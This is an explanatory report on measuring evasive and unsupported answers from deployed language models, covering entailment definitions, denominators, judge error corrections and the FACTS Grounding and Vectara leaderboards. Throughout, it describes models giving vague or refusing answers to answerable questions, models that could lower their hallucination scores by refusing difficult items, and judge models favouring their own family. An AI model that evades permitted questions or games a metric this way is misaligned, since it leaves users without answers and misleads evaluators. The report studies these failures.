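# How Often Deployed Language Models Give Evasive or Unsupported Answers

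## What counts as an evasive or a non-entailed answer

A *non-entailed answer* contains at least one informative claim that its source does not support. An *evasive answer* fails to give information that the model could properly have given, either because the model declines openly or because it replies so vaguely that the reader learns nothing. Published rates for each failure run from almost zero to well over half. They vary partly because the models differ, but much of the variation arises because researchers use the same terms for different events and divide by different totals.

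Here, a *source* is any text used to check an answer. It can be a document the user supplied, a web page the system retrieved, a reference the answer cites, or a reference answer a test's designers wrote in advance. A *claim* is one checkable statement within an answer, so an answer may contain one claim or many.

### Entailment and truth

A source entails a claim when a reader who accepts the source must accept the claim. Suppose the source is this invented document:

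> Marie Curie received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. She shared it with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel.

Suppose someone asks a model about Curie's Nobel Prizes, and the model must answer from a document that names the winners of the 1903 physics prize. The document supports the answer "She shared the 1903 physics prize with two other people", although the reader has to count the names. "She won the chemistry prize in 1911" is true, but nothing in the document supports it. "She won the 1903 physics prize alone" contradicts the document. The last two answers are both non-entailed, but only the "alone" answer is false. An entailed answer can also be false, as an answer of 1905 would be if the document misprinted the year.

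In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) turned this relation into a test that a human annotator can apply. A statement *s* is attributable to a passage *P* if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The annotator reads each statement in its context. "He was 25 years old" is unclear by itself, but after a question about George Harrison's first solo album it means that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. A passage with his birth date and the release date supports that by subtraction. Harder cases need outside knowledge. For example, a passage that gives the running times of three films supports a total for "the trilogy" only if the reader knows that those films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of the test and treat the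 quality of the source separately.

FACTS Grounding, a widely used benchmark, applies the idea to whole answers. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes giving a model a document and a request, then having other language models judge the reply. One of the judging templates labels each sentence as supported by the document, unsupported, contradicted, or not needing support, as with a greeting or an opinion. An answer fails if any informative claim in it lacks support.

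*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) defines an "intrinsic" hallucination as one that misrepresents material in the document and an "extrinsic" hallucination as one that adds material the document lacks. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document do not count as hallucinations. The "alone" answer about Curie is intrinsic, and the chemistry answer is extrinsic.

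Researchers disagree about whether a true addition is a failure. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) allows that correct information from outside the document could improve a summary. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of summaries with human annotations, labels such cases "benign". *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes the benign class as information that world knowledge supports but the article does not contain. However, FaithBench's annotators agreed poorly on when to use the label. The purpose of the request is probably a better guide than any label. A lawyer who asks what a contract provides has no use for a true remark about contracts in general, but a schoolchild reading about Curie may be glad to learn about her chemistry prize.

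The word "hallucination" covers all of this and more. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements, so the chemistry answer would not be one. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), the "hallucination rate" is the share of cases in which a model answered when it should have abstained. Its stress test withholds the source for all 100 questions, so even a correct answer from memory counts as a hallucination. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a test of commercial legal research tools, avoids some of the confusion by coding each response separately for correctness and groundedness.

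### Ways of not answering

A *non-answer* is any response that does not give the information asked for, whatever the reason. If a user asks when Curie died and tells the model to use only the Curie document, the model should say that the date is not in the document, which is a *warranted abstention*. If the user asks who shared the physics prize, a reply that declines to discuss the matter is a *refusal*, which in this case is evasive. "Several distinguished scientists shared in the recognition" is a vague reply, which is equally evasive and harder to catch. "I'm not certain, but I think it was Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel" is a hedge, but it answers the question.

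Jacovi and colleagues give three examples of vague responses that they call "ineligible". In the first, a user supplies a research report on renewable energy, with statistics and case studies, and asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind power. The response is that wind energy is good because it is renewable and clean, "but it has some challenges too". In the second, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told that the company faced challenges that quarter that affected its revenue. In the third, a user asks for the main causes of the Great Depression and is told that it was a difficult time with many causes and effects. All three responses are fully grounded in their documents, so a test that checked only for unsupported claims would pass them.

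For this reason, Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) evaluates responses in two phases. Judge models first disqualify responses that do not sufficiently address the request, then check the rest for support. Jacovi and colleagues disqualified a response only when all three judge models agreed. Even so, this lowered scores by between 1% and 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. In this phase, the judges were given the request but not the document, because that prompt matched human labels better. They could therefore identify an empty reply but could not check whether the document contained the missing details. For that, the benchmark relies on its question writers, who were told to ask only what the document could answer.

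The line between a hedge and a non-answer depends on the grading rule. One rule in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) counts a reply as an abstention if its first sentence contains a phrase such as "not sure" or "unknown". Under that rule, "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1903" is an abstention, even though it gives the correct date. The paper also uses model graders, which read the whole reply. Some models write out long reasoning before they answer and can hit a length limit before they finish. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* codes these unfinished replies as abstentions, whereas *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) classes them separately as "cognitive fixation". *Hallucination-Free?* groups stock refusals with irrelevant or unhelpful replies under "Refusal".

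Telling a warranted abstention from an evasive answer is harder still, because the grader has to know whether the question was answerable, and by whom. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions on Arctic science that allow models to abstain. When the correct option was listed, abstention rates across eight models ranged from 0.0% to 63.0% of responses. When a wrong option replaced the correct one, abstention rose for every model, but the increase was statistically significant for only two. Abstention therefore varied widely between models but depended much less on whether a correct answer was available.

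A model may not know the correct answer even when it is among the options. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) re-asked questions on which models had chosen "Unknown", with that option removed. The models then got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. The paper takes this as proof of bias rather than inability, but the figure supports a weaker reading. If a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, 66% means that it knew about a third of them and that "Unknown" was an honest reply to the other two thirds.

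### Why the two failures need one count

Neither the evasion rate nor the rate of non-entailed answers means much alone, because a model can eliminate evasions by answering every question, even without support, and can eliminate non-entailed answers by answering none. Suppose two models each receive 1,000 answerable questions, and every response is a non-answer, a non-entailed answer, or a supported answer that addresses the question.

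| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Non-answers | 20 | 300 |
| Non-entailed answers | 98 | 35 |
| Supported answers | 882 | 665 |
| Non-entailed, as a share of answers given | 10% (98 of 980) | 5% (35 of 700) |
| Non-entailed, as a share of all questions | 9.8% | 3.5% |
| Non-entailed, as a share of all failures | 83% (98 of 118) | 10% (35 of 335) |

Model B looks two, nearly three, or eight times as good as model A, depending on the denominator, but it leaves 217 more people without a usable answer.

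All three denominators occur in the literature. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) sets out two of them. With *C* correct answers, *W* wrong ones and *A* abstentions among *N* questions, *W*/(*C* + *W*) is the error rate among answers given, and *W*/*N* is the error rate over all questions, which Şenol calls the hallucination rate. Şenol says readers need to see coverage, (*C* + *W*)/*N*, beside the accuracy of the answers given. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of medical assistants that keep a memory of the patient, also reports a "hallucination rate", but divides by failures alone: *W*/(*W* + *A*), if every abstention counts as a failure. That ratio measures what share of failures are wrong answers, not how often the system fails, so it can fall even as a system gets worse. If model A kept all its 98 non-entailed answers and turned 382 of its supported answers into refusals, its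 rate would drop from 83% to about 20%.

The choice of denominator matters as much with real models. OpenAI reports results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and 75% wrong. Accuracy, the usual headline figure, is therefore two points higher for o4-mini. But these results give gpt-5-thinking-mini an error rate of 54% of answers given, 26% of all questions or 33% of all failures, compared with 76%, 75% and 99% for o4-mini.

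Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes a score of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −*L* for an error. To maximize this score, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 75% for a penalty of 3. If a non-entailed answer counts as an error, the invented model A scores 882 − 98*L* and model B 665 − 35*L*, so model A scores higher until the penalty reaches about 3.4. Model A is clearly the better system for somebody who wants gift ideas, but it may not be for somebody who wants drug doses. The ranking of the SimpleQA pair depends much less on the penalty, since gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher at any penalty above about 0.04.

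Methods that reduce wrong answers usually reduce right answers too. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed, which reduced both wrong and right answers. Şenol had eleven models rate their confidence before answering 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, and let them answer only when their confidence was above a threshold. Compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting, this reduced wrong answers from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions and right answers from 86.9% to about 78.7%, so the models lost roughly two right answers for each wrong one they avoided.

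However, one model can abstain far more often than another and still give as many answers that match the reference. *KGHaluBench* (2026) sorted responses as aligned with the reference description, hallucinated or abstained, and found that two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both had 38.80% aligned responses. Llama abstained in about 31% of its responses and hallucinated in 30.00%, while Gemma abstained in under 3% and hallucinated in 58.67%.

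A single reply can contain both failures, which the table's separate classes hide. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that do not exist and inspected 64 replies in which the model had properly abstained. Eleven of them (17.2%) went on to give false or invented information about related concepts. The sample is small, but it shows that a grader who stops reading at "I don't know" will miss some unsupported claims.

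### From claims to answers

Some studies report the share of claims that fail, and others report the share of answers with at least one failed claim. The two rates can differ by a factor of ten or more. If an answer contains *n* claims and each fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At a 2% failure rate per claim, at least one claim fails in about 10% of answers with 5 claims, 33% of answers with 20, and about 64% of answers with 50.

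Failures are probably not independent, since a model that misreads a document once tends to build on the misreading. Without independence, the same 2% of claims could mean anything from 2% of answers, if every claim in a bad answer fails, to 40%, if no answer contains more than one failure. Converting a claim rate into an answer rate therefore requires knowing how many claims the answers contain and how the failures cluster.

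A model can also lower its answer rate by making fewer claims, without making each claim more reliable. The wind-energy response is the extreme case. Kalai and colleagues note that responses with several vague claims complicate any definition of hallucination. They avoid the problem by working with an abstract set of errors, but anyone who publishes a rate for long answers has to deal with it.

### What "deployed" can mean

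Developers release a model in more than one form, and a rate measured on one form may not hold for another. Most benchmarks reach the model through a programming interface, where the tester controls the instructions and the tools. For example, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested proprietary models this way and gave them all the same search engine and description of it. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out some of what the public encounters.

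A consumer product combines a model with the company's hidden instructions, a search system, and often filters that block some topics. Any of these can change the rates of evasive and non-entailed answers. Search may supply the missing source or a bad one, and an instruction to be cautious may turn answers into refusals. *Hallucination-Free?* tested products of this kind, but with questions the researchers chose.

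The third sense is live traffic, or the system's *workload*, which consists of the conversations people actually have with it, with their own mix of tasks, topics, languages and document lengths. Only a rate measured on live traffic describes how often users meet a failure. Test sets that resemble real use may not give a similar rate. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking reports results on a set called Production Benchmarks, which OpenAI built around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. That set covers disallowed content rather than evasion or unsupported claims, but the same selection affects any test whose designers keep hard questions and discard easy ones.

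## How answers are checked, and how often the checkers err

Every failure rate depends on who or what decides which answers fail. Small studies usually rely on people, while large studies leave most of the checking to software, such as a small entailment classifier or a general language model instructed to act as a *judge*. All of these checkers make mistakes, and two judges that are equally accurate by the usual measure can still produce failure rates that differ by a factor of two for the same answers.

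### Splitting the answer and finding the passage

Many checkers begin by splitting the answer into claims. *FActScore* (2023), an early method for long answers, uses a language model to break the text into "atomic facts". The sentence "Curie shared the 1903 physics prize with Becquerel" yields at least three: she won a physics prize, the year was 1903, and Becquerel shared it. A generated text contained 26 to 41 such facts and cost about $4 to check by hand, so *FActScore* also uses a model for the checking. *FBS* (2026), a paper on a new model design, gives a typical instruction for this step: the judge must use only the evidence supplied and label each claim "supported", "not supported" or "unclear". The score is the share of claims labelled "supported", so an unclear claim lowers it as much as an unsupported one.

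Splitting a long answer into parts helps most when the answer is right except for one detail. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, tested a checker that their own company sells on 558 summaries of news articles, 57 of which were unsupported. A commercial model that read each summary whole caught 21 of the 57. The full system, which also checks a summary sentence by sentence, caught 33. The additional errors it caught were mostly small, such as two sides swapped or a wrong quantity. But checking each sentence also makes the system reject fair paraphrases. Of the supported claims from Wikipedia, it accepted 71%, while the single model accepted 88%.

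The checker then needs the part of the source relevant to the claim. A large language model can often read the whole document, but small classifiers cannot. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026), a study of compact detectors, describes the usual workaround. MiniCheck, a widely used open classifier, splits a long source into chunks, scores the claim against each and keeps the highest score. This works when one passage supports the whole claim. But if George Harrison's birth date and his album's release date fall in different chunks, the checker can reject a claim about his age at the album's release even though the source supports it. Keeping the highest score also makes an unsupported claim more likely to pass when the document is long, because it is scored against more chunks.

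### Trained entailment classifiers

Vectara, a company that sells document search with generated answers, publishes the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) and uses it to rank language models on a public leaderboard. HHEM scores a response against a source on a scale from 0 to 1. When Vectara compared two versions of HHEM, it counted responses scoring above 0.5 as factual and the rest as hallucinated. The score depends on more than shared words. In an example from Vectara's model card, the source is "Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny" and the response "Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg" scores only 0.05.

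Vectara's documentation page *Hallucination Evaluation* treats the score as the probability that a summary is free of hallucinations, so 0.95 means a 95% chance. It suggests 0.5 as a starting threshold. Such a threshold discards most of the information in the score. If all of a model's answers scored 0.6, the reported hallucination rate would be zero, although about four in ten answers would contain a hallucination if Vectara's interpretation is right.

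The standard test for such classifiers is LLM-AggreFact, which combines eleven collections of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Its test set has 29,320 claims. The usual measure is *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version at 77.4%. In November 2026 Hobbs and Hinson put the best published system at 79.5% and their own at the same level, with a margin of about one point either way. The best checkers therefore get about one claim in five wrong when the two kinds of claim count equally.

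A checker's accuracy depends heavily on the material. On ExpertQA, a set of expert-curated questions, MiniCheck scores 59.2% and the leading systems of late 2026 score between 59.0% and 60.6%, not far above guessing. *FISCAL* (2025) tested MiniCheck on two collections of financial claims and found plain accuracies of 69.2% and 58.6%, which rose to 75.6% and 62.6% after further training on synthetic financial claims. Long sources are also harder. The only commercial model in Hobbs and Hinson's test had a balanced accuracy of 80.2% on documents under 200 words and 74.7% on those of 800 words or more, though the mix of collections differed between the two groups. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of hallucination detection, concludes that a detector's score reflects both the detector and the benchmark. A high average on LLM-AggreFact is therefore weak evidence about a checker's accuracy on other material,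 such as hospital notes.

### Equal accuracy, different rates

A prompted judge receives the request, the source, the answer and a rule for labelling the answer. Some newer judges, called decision models, return only a choice from a fixed list and a probability for each option, which makes them much cheaper to run. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared five decision models with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, a general language model. One test used 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, a collection of answers and summaries with human labels. The annotators had found unsupported or contradictory content in 943 of these responses, or 35%.

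| Judge | Bad responses missed | Good responses flagged | Balanced accuracy | Hallucination rate the judge would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% | 52% |
| Jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% | 37% |
| Perplexity Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% | 26% |

The last column is calculated from the published error rates. The three judges are equally good by balanced accuracy, but GPT-6 Sol's rate would be twice Perplexity Decider's for the same responses. Jev's rate is closest to the true 35% only because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out at that rate.

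When few claims are unsupported, false alarms can make up most of what a checker flags. LLM-AggreFact contains 16,371 single claims from RAGTruth, of which 1,269 (7.8%) are unsupported. Hobbs and Hinson's system has a balanced accuracy of 87.8% on these, compared with 85.8% for the single commercial model. But it wrongly rejects 15% of the supported claims, while the single model rejects 7%. From those figures, the system would give an unsupported rate of 21%, and the single model 13%, so the system's estimate is further from 7.8% despite its higher accuracy.

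Judges are also less accurate on some kinds of error than on others. GPT-6 Sol's balanced accuracy fell to 77% on contradictions within a text. Jev missed 49% of the contradictions in one collection of documents and 81% in a collection of step-by-step reasoning. A study that combines several kinds of failure into one rate will therefore undercount some of them much more than others.

### Human labels and repeated runs

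Researchers test every other checker against human labels, which are also imperfect. They usually report agreement as kappa, which is 0 when two annotators agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement was fairly good in *RelayS2S* (2026), a paper on spoken dialogue. Three annotators marked 1,000 replies as low quality or not, and each agreed with the panel's majority at a kappa of 0.78 or more. This slightly overstates their agreement, since each annotator's vote helps to form the majority. A Gemini 3 Flash judge reached 0.70. Entailment can be harder to agree on than reply quality, as the weak agreement on FaithBench's "benign" label suggests.

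The same paper ran its judge three times. The label changed between runs for 13.9% of the replies, but the changes mostly cancelled out, and the overall low-quality rate varied by only about half a percentage point. Despite this stability, the judge undercounted low-quality replies. It found 83% of the replies that people had called low quality, and 96% of the replies it flagged were ones that people had flagged too. It therefore reported only about 86% as many low-quality replies as the annotators did, and repeating the run would reproduce the same undercount. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues more generally that answering questions about the judge itself requires human labels or varied wordings of the instructions. Reliability statistics calculated without either describe the test questions and the checklist instead.

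A judge can also agree often with human labels by relying only on the surface form of answers. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) fitted simple predictors that used only surface form. They reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels across five public sets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a well-known test of chat models. The paper proposes a stricter requirement, that a judge keep its verdict when an edit changes only the style and change its verdict when a small edit changes the substance. To test a judge of entailment, for example, an editor might paraphrase a supported sentence, then alter one date in it.

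### Detecting non-answers

The easiest way to count non-answers is to look for a fixed string. The tester tells the model to reply "Not in the document" whenever the source lacks the answer, then counts exact matches. Anyone can reproduce the count, but it misses refusals that use other words. Keyword rules search for a wider set of phrases and catch more refusals, but they also count some hedged answers as refusals. Neither method can detect the vague reply about wind energy, because it contains no refusal phrase.

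Judges can read for meaning, so most recent tests use them. In the recall test of the FACTS suite, Cheng and colleagues give Gemini 2.5 Pro the question, the reference answer and the response, and ask it to grade the response as correct, incorrect, not attempted or unknown. "Unknown" means the grader cannot tell whether the response matches the reference answer. The researchers grade each response three times and average the results. They also tried a panel of models from three developers, which produced the same ranking of the tested models.

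Judging whether an answer is complete is harder. For questions about images, Cheng and colleagues had people list the essential facts a good answer must contain, and used a judge to decide whether a response covered enough of them. The judge caught 83% of the responses that human raters found incomplete, but when it marked a response incomplete, it was right only 65% of the time. A rate of evasive answers based on such labels could be well above the true rate.

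Checkers can also confuse evasive answers with unsupported ones. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Its developers checked 2,989 answers with Lynx-70B, a model built to detect hallucinations. Lynx flagged refusals and incomplete answers along with real hallucinations, and between 43% and 64% of its flags were wrong, depending on the version of the system. The developers therefore had GPT-5 review every flagged answer and classify it as a contradiction, an unsupported addition, an omission, a refusal or unclear. Only contradictions and unsupported additions counted as hallucinations. This second check removes false alarms but cannot catch hallucinations that Lynx missed, because GPT-5 read only the flagged answers.

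Judge models occasionally fail to give a verdict. One judge that Hobbs and Hinson tested returned nothing readable for 13 of 2,992 claims, and they counted those claims as unsupported. Thirteen claims hardly affect the result, but a judge that refused to read medical or political material could noticeably raise the measured failure rate on those topics.

### Judges and their own model family

Developers often use their own models as judges, which raises the suspicion of favouritism, but differences between judges' scores do not prove it. In the first version of FACTS Grounding, Jacovi and colleagues used three judges to score two Gemini models. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave them scores 9 to 12 points higher than GPT-4o did. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores were also higher than GPT-4o's, by 3 to 9 points, so GPT-4o's strictness may explain the gap.

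*Play Favorites* (2025) tries to separate the two explanations by controlling for the quality of each answer. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored their own answers higher, and GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their families. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than their quality warranted. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that read images as well as text and found some self-preference in all of them, relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and weak in GPT-4o. The preference may also extend to other companies' models, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work in which judges favoured models that behaved like them.

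Judges do not always favor models from their own family. *VELD-QA* (2026), a test of question answering over long documents, used Gemini 2.5 Flash as its judge and had GPT-5.5 regrade 3,323 of the answers. Gemini was no more lenient toward Gemini answers, and the two judges ranked the tested configurations similarly. The judge had a reference answer to compare with and did not know which model had written the reply. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which a judge underrated a model from its own family. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a Gemma 4 judge scored it 11.5 points lower.

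Much of the evidence for favouritism comes from general ratings of quality, where a judge's preferences can matter more than when it checks an answer against a document. Using judges from two developers, as FACTS Grounding now does, is a sensible precaution, but their average score can still be biased, and the bias can differ between tested models.

### A worked correction for FACTS Grounding

Cheng and colleagues published enough detail about the second version of FACTS Grounding to estimate how much judge error distorts its scores. They compared several judges and two prompts, v1 and v2, with human labels on 320 responses. The published precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with about 252 grounded responses and 68 ungrounded ones, which makes it possible to work out how many responses each judge passed. The counts below were calculated from the published figures and do not appear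 in the paper.

| Judge and prompt | Grounded responses passed (of 252) | Ungrounded responses passed (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, v2 | 183 (73%) | 22 (32%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, v2 | 210 (83%) | 35 (51%) |
| *Average of the current judges* | *78%* | *42%* |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, v1 | 249 (99%) | 58 (85%) |
| GPT-4o, v1 | 223 (88%) | 48 (71%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, v1 | 198 (79%) | 49 (72%) |
| *Average of the original judges* | *89%* | *76%* |

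Gemini 1.5 Pro has the highest plain accuracy in the comparison, 81%, although it passed 58 of the 68 ungrounded responses. A judge that passed every response would have scored 79%, because most of the responses were grounded. Cheng and colleagues chose their judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on grounded and ungrounded responses. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on that measure with the v2 prompt.

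FACTS Grounding averages the two judges' scores. If *p* is the true share of ungrounded responses, the expected score before any deduction for ineligible responses is:

observed pass rate = (1 − *p*) × 78% + *p* × 42%

A model that never made an unsupported claim would therefore score about 78%, and a model that made one in every response would still score about 42%. That range is only 36 points wide, so a true difference of 10 points between two models would appear as 3.6 points. With the original judges, it would have appeared as only 1.3 points, so changing the judges was a large improvement.

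Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (78% − observed pass rate) / 36%

Correcting for the judges' errors lowers the estimated share of ungrounded responses for good models and raises it for poor ones. Gemini 3 Pro's published score of 69.0% implies that 31% of its responses were ungrounded before the correction and about 25% after it. A score of 50% would imply 50% before the correction and about 78% after it, because the judges let so many bad responses through.

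The 25% estimate is rough. Given the margin on the score and the sampling error from only 320 labelled responses, the true figure could be somewhere between 10% and 40%. The published score also counts ineligible responses as failures, while the formula covers only the judges' grounding labels. If ineligible responses had lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 3 points, its score before that deduction would have been 72.0%, and the estimate would fall to about 17%.

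OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%, which is below the 42% floor, so the correction gives an impossible result: 116% of its responses were ungrounded. The floor is estimated from 68 responses and could be a few points too high by chance, but a lower floor would still imply that nearly all of o3's responses were ungrounded. Ineligible responses may have lowered its score, or the judges may make different errors on o3's responses than on those in the validation set. Ineligible responses would have to be very common to explain the score on their own. If half of o3's responses were ungrounded, the formula predicts a score of 60%, and disqualification would have to lower that by 24 points. In the first version of the benchmark, disqualification lowered scores by no more than 5%.

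Differences in judge error rates therefore probably explain at least part of this. A judge can more easily fail an answer with ten unsupported claims than an answer with one, and a long answer gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. Both effects would push a model below a floor calculated from shorter or less flawed responses.

### Labelling a sample from each model and task

The formula is a version of a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt it to language models. With *q*<sub>1</sub> as the share of good answers that the judge passes and *q*<sub>0</sub> as the share of bad answers that it fails, the estimated share of good answers is:

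(observed pass rate + *q*<sub>0</sub> − 1) / (*q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1)

The correction can still work when the share of bad answers changes, as long as *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> stay the same, but they often change too. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) works through a case in which 65% of a new version's answers are truly good, compared with 63% of the old version's. The judge fails 95% of the bad answers from either version, but it passes 90% of good answers from the old version and only 87% from the new one. That three-point difference makes the new version appear 0.25 points worse than the old one.

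Fiedler found a much larger reversal in real data. In the biology comparison of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, with Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma was 12.7 points behind in the raw scores but actually 4.8 points ahead. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The shared correction failed because the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well for Qwen but hardly at all for Gemma.

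The remedy is to have people label a random sample of answers from each model on each task, and to estimate the judge's errors separately for each. This takes more labour and makes the corrected scores less precise. The correction divides by *q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1, which magnifies every uncertainty in the numerator. For the current FACTS Grounding judges, this denominator is about 0.36, so an uncertainty of one point in the observed score becomes 2.8 points in the corrected score, before adding the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. In Fiedler's biology comparison, correcting each model separately moved the estimated gap to almost zero, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

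Another method, PPI++, works better when the judge is poor. It starts with the result from the human-labelled sample and adjusts it using the difference between the judge's average score on all answers and its average on the labelled ones. The adjustment shrinks as the judge gets worse, until the estimate depends only on the human labels. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of the true 4.8, which fell outside its interval of 6 to 24 points.

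When the judge is weak, it may be better to use only the human labels. Lee and colleagues worked out when their corrected estimate beats human labelling alone for the same number of labels. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, it must be right at least 85% of the time on each, and more often when the true rate is far from one half. They tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two replies. None met the condition, though stronger judges came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

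The FACTS Grounding judges pass 78% of grounded responses and fail 58% of ungrounded ones, well short of that standard. If people labelled 320 responses from one model and found 25% ungrounded, the margin of error would be about 5 points either way, for a range of about 20% to 30%. The judges and the correction give a much wider range for Gemini 3 Pro, from 10% to 40%.

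## Tests in which the model is given the source

The most controlled way to test for unsupported answers is to give the model a document, tell it to use nothing else, and compare its answer with the document. This rules out a failed search or a gap in the model's memory as the cause of a bad answer. Even so, failure rates in these tests range from about 3% to over 70%, and the same model can fail more than twice as often on one test as on another.

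### Summarising a supplied article

Vectara's leaderboard tests only summarisation. Each model receives an article and is told to summarise it using only the passage, without inferring anything. The summary may be no longer than a fifth of the article. If the text is missing, unreadable, irrelevant or insufficient, the model may reply only "I am unable to summarize this text." HHEM then scores each summary, and Vectara counts any score below 0.5 as a hallucination.

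The hallucination rate covers only the articles that a model summarised, so a model could improve its rate by refusing the difficult ones. For this reason, Vectara also publishes an answer rate, and its chart of the 25 best models in late 2025 left out any model that answered less than 95% of the time. Refusals can still lower the rate of a model that meets this threshold. For example, if a model would hallucinate on 8% of all articles but refused to summarise 5%, all from among those 8%, its published rate would be 3.2%. No model's refusals are likely to match its errors so closely, but small differences in hallucination rate between models with different answer rates mean little.

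HHEM does not penalize vague summaries, because it checks only whether the article supports them. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* acknowledges that a model could also avoid hallucinations by copying parts of the article.

The original version of the leaderboard used 1,000 articles with a median length of about 217 words. Vectara excluded explicit material that models might refuse to summarise. It counted any response of five words or fewer as a refusal, a rule that would miss the seven-word sentence that models may now use. By August 2025 the leaders were almost level, with hallucination rates in Vectara's table of 0.6% for AntGroup's Finix-S1-32B, 0.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.8% for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. With 1,000 articles, those rates amount to about six, seven and eight summaries with hallucinations, so the order could easily be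 due to chance.

The answer rates in the same table differ much more. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had a hallucination rate of 1.1% but answered only 89.5% of the time, while o3-mini always answered. Kimi K2 therefore produced a summary that passed the check for about 88.5% of the articles, and o3-mini did so for 99.2%.

In late 2025 Vectara replaced the articles with a new set of over 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They cover ten subjects, including law, medicine, finance and sport. About half are complex texts, such as a reference manual for a processor, and the rest are simpler. Hallucination rates rose sharply. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then newly released, had a rate of 13.6% and ranked outside the top 25. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%.

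Vectara also found that rates were consistently higher for complex articles than for simple ones, that they tended to rise with article length, and that some subjects were harder than others for most models. The effect of length is difficult to interpret. According to DEV.co's *hallucination leaderboard*, a guide for developers, the articles run from 50 to 24,000 words. Summaries are limited to a fifth of the article's length, so the shortest article allows ten words and the longest allows 4,800, which could contain hundreds of claims. A model could therefore produce more bad summaries of long articles even if each claim were just as reliable. HHEM may also make more mistakes on long texts, as other checkers do.

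Vectara has a commercial interest in the results. It sells access to HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and its announcement of the new board ends by recommending both. High hallucination rates across the industry help sell such tools. Vectara's own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, also appeared near the top of the August table, with a rate of 0.9%. None of this shows that the figures are wrong, but nobody outside the company can repeat the test because the articles are private.

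### Why FACTS Grounding finds more failures

FACTS Grounding also uses documents of up to 32,000 tokens, from finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. Its requests include questions and rewriting tasks as well as summaries, and all call for long answers. For the second version, published in December 2025, Cheng and colleagues kept the original prompts but changed the judges. The same models fail much more often in this version than in Vectara's test.

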